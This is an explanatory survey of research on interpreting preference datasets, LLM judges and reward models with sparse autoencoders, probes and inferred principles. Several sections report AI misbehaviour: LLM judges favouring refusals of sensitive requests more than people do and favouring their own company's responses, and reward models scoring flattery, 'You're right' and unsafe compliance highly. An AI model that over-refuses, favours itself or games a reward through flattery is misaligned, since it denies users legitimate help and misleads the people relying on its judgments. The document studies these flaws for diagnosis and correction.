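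Even so, the SAE helps. In one comparison, an average of 19.6 of its 32 features got a description that passed. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, managed only 4.9 of 32 from the same differences. (The full feature lists are a little longer, with 160 usable features across the seven datasets, or about 23 each.)

### Turning features into win-rate changes

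Up to this point the method uses no labels. To bring them in, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression for each feature:

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the annotator chose response A, *z*<sub>*j*</sub> is the value of feature *j*, and ℓ<sub>Δ</sub> is the difference in word count. Both *z*<sub>*j*</sub> and ℓ<sub>Δ</sub> are rescaled to a standard deviation of one, so an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds that A wins by e<sup>β</sup>, or about 1.5 if β is 0.4.

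Odds are awkward to interpret, so the researchers also report a win-rate change. They drop the pairs on which the feature is zero and replace *z*<sub>*j*</sub> with *D*, which is 1 if the feature is positive and 0 if it is negative. After refitting the regression, they average

$$\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)-\sigma(\alpha+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

over the pairs. This is the predicted chance that A wins if A has more of the property, minus the chance that it wins if B has more, with the difference in length held constant.

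The feature for refusing a request has a win-rate change of −31 points on LMArena. This is the difference between two probabilities, which should lie about equally far from 50% because the order of the responses is random. A refusal therefore wins about 34% of the time against an alternative of the same length, and the alternative wins about 66%. The refusal's win rate would be 19% only if the change were measured from 50%.

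The regression also analyzes one feature at a time. If structured responses tend to answer the question more directly, it attributes the same votes to both features.

### The responses limit what the labels can show

A dataset's measurable preferences are the properties that vary within its pairs, and its expressed preferences can only come from these. Two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied show how much the measurable preferences depend on how the builders obtained the responses.

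Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses were drawn independently from 21 language models, and they differ in whether they engage with the prompt at all. For example, some give substantive information about abortion, while others decline to take a position. Three of the 23 usable features concern whether the model calls itself an AI, a language model or a conversational assistant. These phrases seem typical of particular models, so an annotator who dislikes one of those models for some other reason will appear to dislike the phrase.

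Community Alignment used a single model, prompted to write four responses with "diverse values". Its features are about content, such as luxury, sustainability, outdoor activities, food, tradition and time management. PRISM has no feature about sustainability. None of Community Alignment's 31 usable features is about refusing a request, so its labels provide little evidence about whether these annotators minded refusals.

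The same kind of annotator, with the same instruction, would therefore seem to care about quite different things. Dataset builders can check for this before they pay for any labels.

The number of expressed preferences also varies widely. On Community Alignment, 29 of the 31 usable features predicted the label, compared with seven of 22 on LMArena. Community Alignment is the largest of the datasets, and with enough pairs even a win-rate change of two or three points can pass a significance test, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that its annotators were pickier.

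### How much of the choice the features capture

Useful features should predict choices on their own. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly picked pair in which A won than to one in which B won. Guessing gives 0.5. To estimate the best achievable result, they trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on each dataset. Across the five main datasets, the reward models averaged 0.766 and the 32 features averaged 0.672.

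| Dataset | SAE features | Full embedding difference | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |

On average, the features achieve 84% of the embedding difference's improvement over guessing and 67% of the reward model's. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier workshop paper that led to the study, found that five to ten concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict.

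The results vary widely between datasets. On LMArena the features recover 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but on HH-RLHF they recover only 30%. Most of the loss on HH-RLHF occurs before the SAE is applied, since the score falls from 0.789 with the reward model to 0.647 with the full embedding difference. Either the embeddings don't capture what those annotators responded to, or a linear regression can't extract it.

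A reward model trained on HH-RLHF evidently uses information that these features of text-embedding-3-small don't capture. Identifying that information requires looking at features inside the reward model.

The main analysis embeds only the responses, so part of that information may lie in how a response relates to its prompt. Adding terms that combine the prompt and response embeddings raised the AUC on HH-RLHF to 0.674, but including the prompt added less than 0.01 on average across the approaches compared.

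Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with an open embedding model, ModernBERT, to see whether the choice of model matters. They matched each feature from one model to the feature from the other with the most similar description. They call the matches qualitatively very similar, and several are, such as two features about refusing to help with unethical behaviour. But this method gives every feature a match, even when no description is close. One of the five published matches pairs a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action with one about brief answers that lack detail. Someone who read only the second description would not learn that the difference involved harm.

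Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, but the method never used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 checked whether an explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. For example, one annotator wrote that the list format made a cycling route easier to follow, and the strongest feature for that pair was about itemised lists.

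The comparison shows that the features pick up differences people notice. It is weaker evidence that the features capture preferences, because GPT-5 was instructed to ignore direction. For example, if the feature is "does not discuss AI" and the annotator enjoyed the discussion of AI, the pair counts as a match. Annotators comparing responses will naturally mention how they differ, whichever they favour.

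Finally, three machine-learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 features that predicted choices. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues fairly call this a basic "sniff test". The raters judged whether the descriptions were clear and worth following up, but a clear description can still be wrong about its feature.

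### What annotators and voters preferred

In most of the datasets, people favoured responses that answered the question directly and responses that used headings and lists rather than plain paragraphs. On Community Alignment, the win-rate change was +36 points for direct and practical answers and −48 for prose instead of lists, the largest effect in that dataset. Earlier research had found both preferences, so Movva and colleagues treat them as a check that the method works.

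A sizeable minority of annotators can have preferences that differ from the average. The researchers estimated a separate coefficient for each Community Alignment annotator who had rated enough conversations, and annotators disagreed more about prose than about any other feature. About 18% preferred prose to lists. Adjusting for this preference, using up to 16 conversations from each annotator, improved predictions of that annotator's other choices by about one point of AUC.

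Refusals divide the datasets themselves, as the features closest to the subject show.

| Dataset | What the response does | Win-rate change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |

Annotators of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF preferred the refusal when the request was harmful, but LMArena's voters preferred the response that complied. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs with the highest values and found correct refusals of toxic requests next to responses that complied, often with sexual content. The voters nearly always chose the latter, so their preference wasn't a reaction to chatbots refusing innocent questions. LMArena's visitors write their own prompts, which means these voters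 were rejecting refusals of their own requests.

PRISM's annotators disliked responses that declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic (−14), but also those that asserted a definite opinion (−8). They liked a neutral tone (+9).

However, the LMArena feature is broader than its description. It is active on 16% of pairs, while a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. Related features can also have inconsistent win-rate changes. Avoiding sexual content has a change of −14 on LMArena, and the effect persisted when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. A feature described as producing explicit content instead of refusing has a change of only +1. If both descriptions were accurate, one would expect the second change to be much larger.

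The Reddit list has the same problem. The feature described as long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes has a change of +29 points, while the one described as detailed responses with explanations has a change of −10. The two features must differ in some way that the descriptions leave out. Anyone who wants to know whether Reddit users like detail would have to read the pairs, as Movva and colleagues advise.

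Because each dataset has its own SAE, the researchers needed another way to compare preferences directly across datasets. They picked 12 general descriptions and had GPT-5-mini mark which response in a pair better fitted each one, using 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while the largest effect on PRISM was a preference against it. A critical stance that emphasised harms made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit but less likely on Community Alignment.

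These conflicts matter because developers often train on several datasets at once. A model trained on both LMArena and HH-RLHF gets opposite signals about jokes, and ordinary training has no way to represent who was asking or judging. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (2025) suggests one way to separate these signals. It fits a regression across eight domains in which each concept has a shared effect and an additional effect specific to each domain. A developer could then see that directness helps in every domain and jokes only in some.

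### The case of sustainability

Responses that emphasised sustainability did badly on Community Alignment, with a win-rate change of −34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. Besides the advice on second-hand formal wear, one response discussed hosting companies that use renewable energy when a beginner wanted help with building a website. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

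Other features from the same dataset support this explanation. A response lost 20 points for emphasising community ties, 19 for technology and 14 for economics. The model was instructed to write responses with diverse values, and it seems to have done so by working a value into answers that didn't need one. Annotators apparently disliked these additions, whichever value the model chose.

Politics may still play some part, since the effect of sustainability varied significantly with annotators' political views, as well as with their country. If individual coefficients follow a normal distribution, as the researchers assumed, about 10% of annotators would favour the sustainable response even in these pairs.

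A reward model trained on the data could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even if the user had asked how to reduce household emissions. Similarly, a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to sound certain about everything. The dataset's annotators disliked responses that expressed uncertainty (−14), perhaps because many of those responses failed to help.

The regression can't settle such questions. People usually choose between options that differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference drove the choice (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026, *From Weights to Words*). Here the responses also differ in relevance to the prompt, which the regression doesn't control for.

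An experiment could identify the cause better. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024) deliberately varied the assertiveness and complexity of responses, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with their rewritten responses. For sustainability, one could add the same advice about second-hand clothes to some answers about formal wear and some about reducing waste. If annotators objected to the advice only in the answers about formal wear, relevance would be the cause. Such experiments only test properties that somebody has already thought of, but an SAE can suggest properties to test.

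### Flipping the labels

Movva and colleagues ran one experiment on the data, which tested what a model learns from the labels, not why people chose as they did. They took the LMArena pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a reward model on the result. They tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a reward model has to pick the right response and random guessing would score 25% on safety.

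With the original labels, the reward model scored 8.9% on safety. Choosing at random would have given about 25%, so the model had learned to favour unsafe responses. With 1,000 labels flipped, it scored 46.2%, and its results on other subjects, such as maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. The flipped pairs came from two LMArena releases with roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small number of pairs had a large effect on safety.

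This is good evidence that the feature finds pairs that matter for training, despite any weaknesses in its description. It doesn't show that an SAE is necessary, because the comparison is with unflipped data, and a developer who already suspected a problem could have asked a language model to find the refusals. The SAE's advantage is that it didn't require anyone to suspect a problem first. The corrected reward model scored 46.2%, so it still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

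Flipping labels makes the affected pairs record the researchers' view of what a chatbot should do instead of the voters'. LMArena's public ranking of chatbots uses the same votes. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the flipped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of the rating gap between some chatbots may therefore come from how often they refuse.

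### Asking a language model for the principles

There is a more direct way to explain a preference dataset, which is to show the pairs to a language model and ask what the annotators wanted. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a method of this kind. The name refers to Constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and a language model uses them to label responses. Findeis and colleagues start from the labels and look for principles that would reproduce them:

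$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{such that } |c|\le n$$

Here *p*<sub>*o*</sub> stands for the original choices, *p*<sub>*M*</sub>(*c*) for the choices a language model *M* makes when it follows the list of principles *c*, and *n* for the maximum number of principles.

The researchers give a language model one labelled pair at a time and ask for candidate rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar rules and keep one from each group. The language model then applies each rule to many pairs, either choosing a response or marking the rule as not relevant. The researchers discard rules that don't help to recover the labels or are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, and rank the rest by the number of correct choices minus the number of incorrect ones.

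One test reversed all the labels in AlpacaEval, a dataset of human choices. Without principles, GPT-4o's choices matched only 27% of the reversed labels. With principles derived from 65 pairs, they matched 66% on pairs it hadn't seen. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. A low score can therefore mean either that the principles are wrong or that the model's training outweighs the instruction to apply them.

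Some of these results can be compared with those from the SAEs. Findeis and colleagues report how often annotators chose the response that a rule favours, and doubling the distance from 50% makes this comparable to a win-rate change. On Chatbot Arena, annotators chose the response with a numbered list 62.3% of the time, equivalent to about +25 points. Movva and colleagues report +19 points for headings, lists and bold text, with length held constant. Both methods also show a preference for neutrality on PRISM, where annotators chose the more neutral response 58% of the time, compared with only 40.8% on Chatbot Arena.

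Movva and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets, using each method's top ten features per dataset, for a total of 50 per method. With length controlled, 43 of the SAE features predicted the label, compared with 28 of the principles. In a regression with both sets, 34 SAE features and 21 principles remained significant, so each set has predictive information that the other lacks. The principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight were significant in the joint regression, compared with four SAE features.

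The principles tended to be general, such as answering with specifics, and none of the top ten for LMArena mentioned unsafe content or formatting. The default settings may partly explain this. Only 8.8% of LMArena pairs contain an explicit refusal, so the 10% rule could remove a principle about refusing even if it predicted those votes almost perfectly. Findeis and colleagues did find the preference for numbered lists on Chatbot Arena when they generated 400 candidates and picked out the suspicious ones by hand.

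Both methods use a language model to put differences into words, but at different stages. With an SAE, the embedding model determines which differences become features, and GPT-5 describes them without seeing which response won. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, the language model sees the label and proposes a reason for it, so it may propose reasons that only sound plausible. Later tests remove reasons that don't fit the data, but Findeis and colleagues point out that several different lists could fit equally well, and that a principle can predict the annotators' choices without being one they followed. Neither method needs the labels to come from people, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies SAEs of embedding differences to choices made by AI judges.

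## Language-model judges: the same pairs labelled by AI

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) compared the two kinds of label in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, which Wedgwood presented at an ICLR workshop in April. They had three commercial models (gpt-5.1, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash-preview) judge 27,734 pairs from three datasets that people had already labelled. They also had gpt-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments that gave academic or legal advice. Like Movva and colleagues, they removed prompts with an objectively correct answer.

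PRISM and Community Alignment contain different responses, so comparing them can make similar annotators seem to have different tastes. Relabelling the same pairs avoids this problem, because the prompts and responses stay fixed and only the labeller changes. If gpt-5.1 chooses responses with some feature more often than people do, the difference can't come from the responses. The judge's choices may still depend on something else that tends to occur with the feature.

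A gap between people and a judge can also reflect consistency instead of taste. If two responses are equally good, only one has a bulleted list, and 60% of people choose the one with the list, the win-rate change is +20 points. A judge with an equally mild leaning but no randomness would choose the list every time, which gives +100 points. A difference in sign is therefore better evidence of different tastes than a difference in size.

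The labellers also worked under different conditions. Annotators who chat with a model judge replies to their own requests, whereas the LLM judges read someone else's request inside a fixed judging prompt taken from the JudgeBench benchmark.

### How often the labellers agree

| | gpt-5.1 | claude-sonnet-4.5 | gemini-3-flash-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human label | 70.0% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
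| Average agreement with the other two judges | 81.9% | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Chose the response shown second | 53.1% | 61.2% | 52.1% |

Agreement of about 70% with people isn't low for this kind of data. Ouyang and colleagues' trained labellers agreed with each other only slightly more often, though on different pairs.

The judges' higher agreement with one another could mean that they are less noisy than people, or that they share a bias. To test which, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared the scores of 42 judges with human scores on two benchmarks in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% of the human level. Most of that gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. The judges therefore seem to share a standard on matters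 of taste, and people don't give that standard the same weight.

The last row of the table shows position bias. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith randomised the order of the responses, so an unbiased judge would choose the second one about half the time, as people did. Claude chose it 61.2% of the time. One simple explanation would be that Claude ignored the content of 22% of the pairs and picked the second response in all of those. Because the order was random, those verdicts would be unrelated to any feature of the responses, and a true win-rate change of 20 points would show up as about 16. This alone could make Claude's preferences look weaker than the other judges'.

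### Features that can be described and features that predict

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith compared five methods of extracting concepts from text embeddings. For each method, they measured how many features a language model could describe accurately and how well all the features together predicted a judge's choices. The methods range from principal component analysis, which needs no labels, through sparse autoencoders, to networks trained on the judge's choices.

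An SAE trained on pair differences, as in Movva and colleagues' study, did best on description, with 18 describable features out of 32, compared with four for principal component analysis. Its AUC for predicting the verdicts was 0.61 to 0.66. The supervised methods reached 0.81 to 0.84, but few of their features could be described.

The supervised networks work much like small reward models. For a prompt embedding *p* and a response embedding *r*, the input is

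$$\phi(p,r)=[\,p;\; r;\; p\odot r;\; |p-r|\,]$$

which joins the two embeddings, their entry-by-entry product and the absolute difference between them. Two hidden layers reduce this to a layer of 32 numbers, which serve as the concepts, and a final linear layer turns those into a score. Training compares the scores of the two responses and adjusts the network to predict which one the judge chose.

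Nothing in this training encourages the 32 numbers to represent separate ideas. If the judge favours answers that are specific, polite and long, the network can mix all three qualities into every number without losing accuracy. Allowing an SAE only a few active features per pair encourages it to represent these qualities separately, but it is trained only on the responses, so several of its features may represent differences that don't affect the judge's choice.

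The SAE's AUC exceeds the 0.5 expected from guessing by roughly a third to a half as much as the supervised methods' AUCs do. The features that people can name therefore leave out much of what predicts a verdict. They probably account for even less than these figures suggest, since the AUC uses all 32 SAE features, including the 14 without an accurate description.

But the gap doesn't prove that the judges rely on ideas that are hard to describe. The supervised networks take the prompt as input, while the SAE receives only the difference between the responses. A judge might prefer whichever response is more relevant to the question, a simple preference that is hard to detect without the prompt. The supervised networks can also combine properties in non-linear ways, for example by rewarding detail only up to a point. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt barely improved predictions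 of human choices, so the other differences may matter more, but they didn't test these judges.

Whatever the cause, a list of named preferences may look complete to a developer auditing a judge and still leave out most of what decides the verdicts.

### Where judges and people part

The judges favoured refusals of sensitive requests more than people did. Earlier research found the same, so this result is partly a check on the method. The difference also matters for training, because a developer who replaced human labels with a judge's verdicts would reward refusals more often, even on the same responses.

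Less expected differences appeared in responses about how to approach a new situation, where the judges favoured concreteness and empathy more than people did, and flexibility less. With only one prompt and two answers to go on, a definite plan may be easier to assess than advice to see how things go, although the study doesn't test this explanation.

The judge gpt-5.1, an OpenAI model, also favoured OpenAI responses. This looks like self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from itself or related models, but the OpenAI responses may also have been better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this problem by adding gold judgments, which are independent verdicts on which response is better. In that study, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own responses high scores, and the gold judgments suggested that those responses may have been better. The human labels in Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith's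 data are a weaker substitute. They can show that gpt-5.1 favours OpenAI responses more than people do, but not whose judgments are right.

### Agreement below chance on Reddit advice

The advice pairs come from SHP-2, a dataset of Reddit comments. The judge gpt-5.1 agreed with the Reddit votes on these pairs only about 30% of the time.

On legal questions, gpt-5.1 strongly disfavoured comments that pointed to outside resources, while Reddit users rated them highly. Reddit users also preferred advice that told people to take action themselves. One feature describes comments that focus on the facts or formal procedures and avoid suggesting surveillance equipment or lawsuits. Its win-rate change was about 16 points higher for gpt-5.1 than for Reddit users. On academic questions, gpt-5.1 favoured longer, more formal comments, while Reddit users favoured concise, informal ones.

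These differences sound plausible, but the 30% figure is odd. A judge whose choices were unrelated to the voters' would agree with them half the time. At 30% agreement, the judge usually chose the losing comment, so reversing its choices would predict the votes with 70% accuracy.

Noise in the votes can't explain this, because noise should pull agreement towards 50% and no further. The votes are very noisy, as Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, their documentation for the earlier version of the dataset. Reddit displays each comment's score, and a high score attracts further votes. The winning comment also isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

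One possible explanation is that somebody accidentally reversed the human labels. In SHP, a label of 1 means that comment A, the first of the two, won. In Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith's equations, the responses are numbered 0 and 1, and a label of 1 means that response 1, the second, won. If code stored comment A as response 0 and copied the label unchanged, every human choice in the advice data would be backwards. The true agreement would then be about 70%, the same as on the general pairs and close to the 72–73% accuracy that Ethayarajh and colleagues report for models they trained on SHP.

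This is a conjecture, and gpt-5.1 and Reddit users may really have opposite tastes. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit voters reward flippant jokes, which fits a preference for informal comments. The dataset includes each comment's Reddit score, so reading a few dozen pairs alongside their scores would show whether the labels are reversed. If they are, the findings about gpt-5.1's own preferences would still hold, since they don't depend on the votes, but every comparison with Reddit users in these two domains would need to be redone.

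### From a judge's choices to its activations

All the features in Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith's study come from a separate embedding model, so each pair has the same feature values for all three judges. The judges differ only in how strongly those features are associated with their choices. The results describe what the judges choose, and the same choices can have different explanations. If gpt-5.1 picks formal answers, it may have a concept of formality, or it may respond to signs of expertise that tend to appear in formal text. Outside researchers can't examine the inside of these three judges to tell which, because the companies don't publish the models.

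Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, recorded the activations of 50 open language models as they compared two responses. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, to predict which response people had chosen. In one test, they used the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark built so that the worse response looks better. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders of the responses, matched the human label 45.6% of the time, while the probe matched it 84.6% of the time.

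Much of that lead may come from length, since always choosing the shorter response would score 79.9% on this benchmark. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface properties, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above its 50.7% with shuffled labels. On HH-RLHF, where length barely predicts the human choice, the probe did no better than the judges' verdicts averaged over both response orders.

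This contrast pairs human labels with the judge's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about what people prefer, but on LLMBar the judges' verdicts clearly fail to reflect it. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information one can decode from a judge, components that influence its verdict, and information the judge used. They present evidence for the first two and leave the third open.

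To test whether activations influence the verdict, the researchers changed them in 41 judges partway through a comparison. Copying in activations from a different comparison could flip the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict couldn't be read reliably from the activations until about 91%. The researchers also found a direction for length in each judge. Removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, but the judges didn't agree with people any more often. So a direction can control a bias in the verdict without providing the better judgement that the probe found.

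A judge's activations also contain signs of an unreliable verdict before the judge gives it. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), linear probes predicted whether four judges would change their choice if the two responses were swapped. Probes trained on one benchmark also worked on another without adjustment. The study doesn't claim that the activations cause the flips.

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) tested self-preference by adding vectors to a judge's activations. Three of the four vectors corrected 97% of the votes in which the judge had wrongly favoured its own response. Adding a description of the bias to the judge's prompt corrected none, and training the judge with DPO corrected 49%. These results suggest that a single direction captures part of self-preference, though others in the study suggest several directions or a non-linear representation.

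*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) comes closer to the AlphaZero method. Xu, Li and colleagues studied judges that score one answer at a time, and compared each answer with a version that had the same content but a different framing, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. They kept the pairs in which the framing substantially changed the judge's score, and used the differences in that judge's activations to find a direction for each bias. Both the selection of pairs and the vectors depend on the judge itself, so each direction describes the judge much more directly than a feature from an embedding model does.

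Adding the direction reproduced the biased scores on unaltered answers, and subtracting it restored normal scores on altered ones. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that the direction is sufficient to control the bias, but they don't claim that the judge normally produces the bias through it. They chose all seven biases in advance, so their method can't find an unexpected preference such as the one for concreteness.

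A judge's verdict may not fully reflect its evaluation. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked Gemma-3-12B how similar two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake were. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Across five models, the researchers traced both kinds of answer to shared components in the middle and later layers, followed by separate components for each answer format. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, found a related division in two models trained to evaluate generated text. When these models rate summaries, earlier layers compare errors and later layers write the rating. Most of this evidence concerns single texts. If the same holds for pairs, some of the preferences that researchers infer from a judge's choices could depend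 on the answer format they request.

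## Reward models: features inside the model that gives the score

A reward model's last layer turns an activation directly into a score, so the answer format can't affect the result. Many reward models are also public, so researchers can change an activation partway through the network and measure the score again.

That allows a test that text embeddings don't. A feature of a text embedding may predict which response people chose, but a researcher can't remove it from the annotators' reading of the text and ask them to choose again. In a reward model, the researcher can subtract the feature from the activation and let the remaining layers run as usual. If feature *i* has the value *f*<sub>*i*</sub> and the direction **d**<sub>*i*</sub>, its effect on the score *r* is

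$$\Delta_i = r(\mathbf{x}) - r(\mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i)$$

where **x** is the original activation. A positive Δ<sub>*i*</sub> means that the feature raises the score.

Only the difference between the two scores matters for a pair, so a feature influences the choice only if it affects the scores of the chosen and rejected responses differently. A feature can be much more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones and still not affect the score if later layers don't use it.

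### Removing features from a GPT-J preference model

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann ran this test on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, made by training GPT-J, an early open language model, on HH-RLHF. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each at six of the model's layers.

The search for important features used the 2,000 pairs, out of about 155,000, in which the chosen response outscored the rejected one by the most. This favours features with large effects and could miss features that matter only when the two scores are close.

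Removing 32,000 features one at a time would take a great deal of computing, so the researchers first estimated the effects with attribution patching:

$$\Delta_i \approx f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, r$$

The gradient ∇<sub>**x**</sub>*r* gives the change in score for a small change in each entry of the activation, and the same gradient can be used to estimate the effect of every feature. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, which may be wrong for large changes. The researchers therefore used a four-step version that follows the curve more closely, then actually removed each of the 300 features with the largest estimates. This took about a hundredth of the compute needed to remove every feature.

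One of these features was active on statements such as "I don't know". In one pair, removing it raised the chosen response's reward from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response didn't activate the feature, so its reward stayed the same and the gap widened by 1.23 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by about 3.4.

The feature had therefore counted against a response that the labeller preferred. Labellers may still dislike such statements in general. A reader of the post counted strings in the HH-RLHF training data and found 230 pairs where "I don't know" appeared only in the rejected response and 165 where it appeared only in the chosen one, so the phrase was in the rejected response in 58% of these pairs. This agrees with Movva and colleagues' finding that the dataset's labellers disliked expressions of uncertainty.

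Web addresses are more clearly associated with rejected responses. The string "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the chosen response in 199. Several features in the reward model were active on parts of web addresses and lowered the score.

### Writing prompts to test a feature

Riggs and Brinkmann also wrote short prompts and responses to check their descriptions of the features. For a question about the capital of France, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than both the correct answer and a "yo mama" joke. Removing the feature raised the score of every response that activated it, but a gap in scores remained. Some of that gap came from punctuation, which Riggs and Brinkmann hadn't kept constant in the prompts.

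The results for repeated text are averages over five questions and four paraphrases. Removing the relevant features had a large effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on the comparison responses. The comparison responses are an important control, because if their scores had changed too, the result might only have shown that the reward model works badly after any interference.

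Other prompts showed that the score could rise without the answer improving. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about Paris raised its score. So did telling the user "You're right" and admitting to a mistake, which also raised scores on questions about Huckleberry Finn, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Removing three features reduced the increase from admitting a mistake but didn't eliminate it.

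The features rarely explained all of a score difference, and the researchers give no overall percentage for the rest. In one case, they removed a feature for repeated text and then found that a second feature, active on the punctuation after the repetition, accounted for most of the remaining gap. In another, they removed the five strongest web-address features, but a fake web address still scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris. The effect may have been spread over more features than they removed, or the SAEs may have failed to represent part of it. The SAEs reconstructed activations poorly in the later layers, which are closest to the score.

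Riggs suggested training an SAE to preserve score differences as well as activations. *IR³* (2026) uses a loss of this kind, with an extra penalty for reconstruction errors along the direction from which the last layer computes the score. An SAE might otherwise reproduce 99% of an activation and lose the 1% that the score depends on.

### Was the model too weak?

In the comments, one reader called the features very superficial and asked whether the SAEs or the reward model caused this. Riggs thought it was the reward model. He considered GPT-J a weak starting point and HH-RLHF inconsistent, and he said the reward model didn't separate chosen from rejected responses well. He said he would be very surprised to find the same problems in ChatGPT's reward model.

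Judging by his figures, the model seems to have been even worse than he implied. The chosen response's score exceeded the rejected one's by an average of 1.04 over about 156,000 pairs, but by 1.36 over the 136,000 used for training. If both averages are right, the average over the other 20,000 must be about −1.1, so the model scored the rejected responses higher, on average, on pairs it hadn't seen.

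The reader who counted the strings also suggested that the model may behave more sensibly on the kind of response it was trained on, and crudely only on artificial ones. Riggs agreed that this was probably true of "Thank you. No problem!", since he believed that no response in the dataset contained both phrases.

A third commenter asked whether SAEs were needed, since developers already read high-scoring responses, guess what earned the score and edit the text to check. Riggs answered that an edit often changes more than intended. For example, shortening a response may also remove its final full stop, and the features would show both changes. He didn't compare the two approaches, so the post shows that SAE features can lead to good guesses about a reward model, but not that they lead to better ones.

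### SAFER: ranking features by the contrast

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, selected features by comparing activations on chosen and rejected responses. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, two safety datasets. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through the network.

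They read the activations at the last token of each sentence, which they expected to represent its overall meaning. For each feature *i*, they added up the activations over all the chosen responses to get *h*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup>, and over all the rejected ones to get *h*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−</sup>. The feature's score is

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+} + h_i^{-} + C}$$

where *C* is the average of *h*<sup>+</sup> + *h*<sup>−</sup> over all features. It keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. If *C* is 300, a feature with totals of 900 and 300 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores less than 0.01, although both are three times as active on the chosen side.

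The totals aren't divided by length, so longer chosen responses would raise every score. This shouldn't matter much for the top features. If chosen responses had 20% more sentences and a feature was equally common in both, its score would be below 0.1, whereas the highest-ranked feature scored 0.59.

GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for how closely they related to safety. In a check on 100 random features, it gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time. Li and colleagues kept 32 features with a rating of 5.

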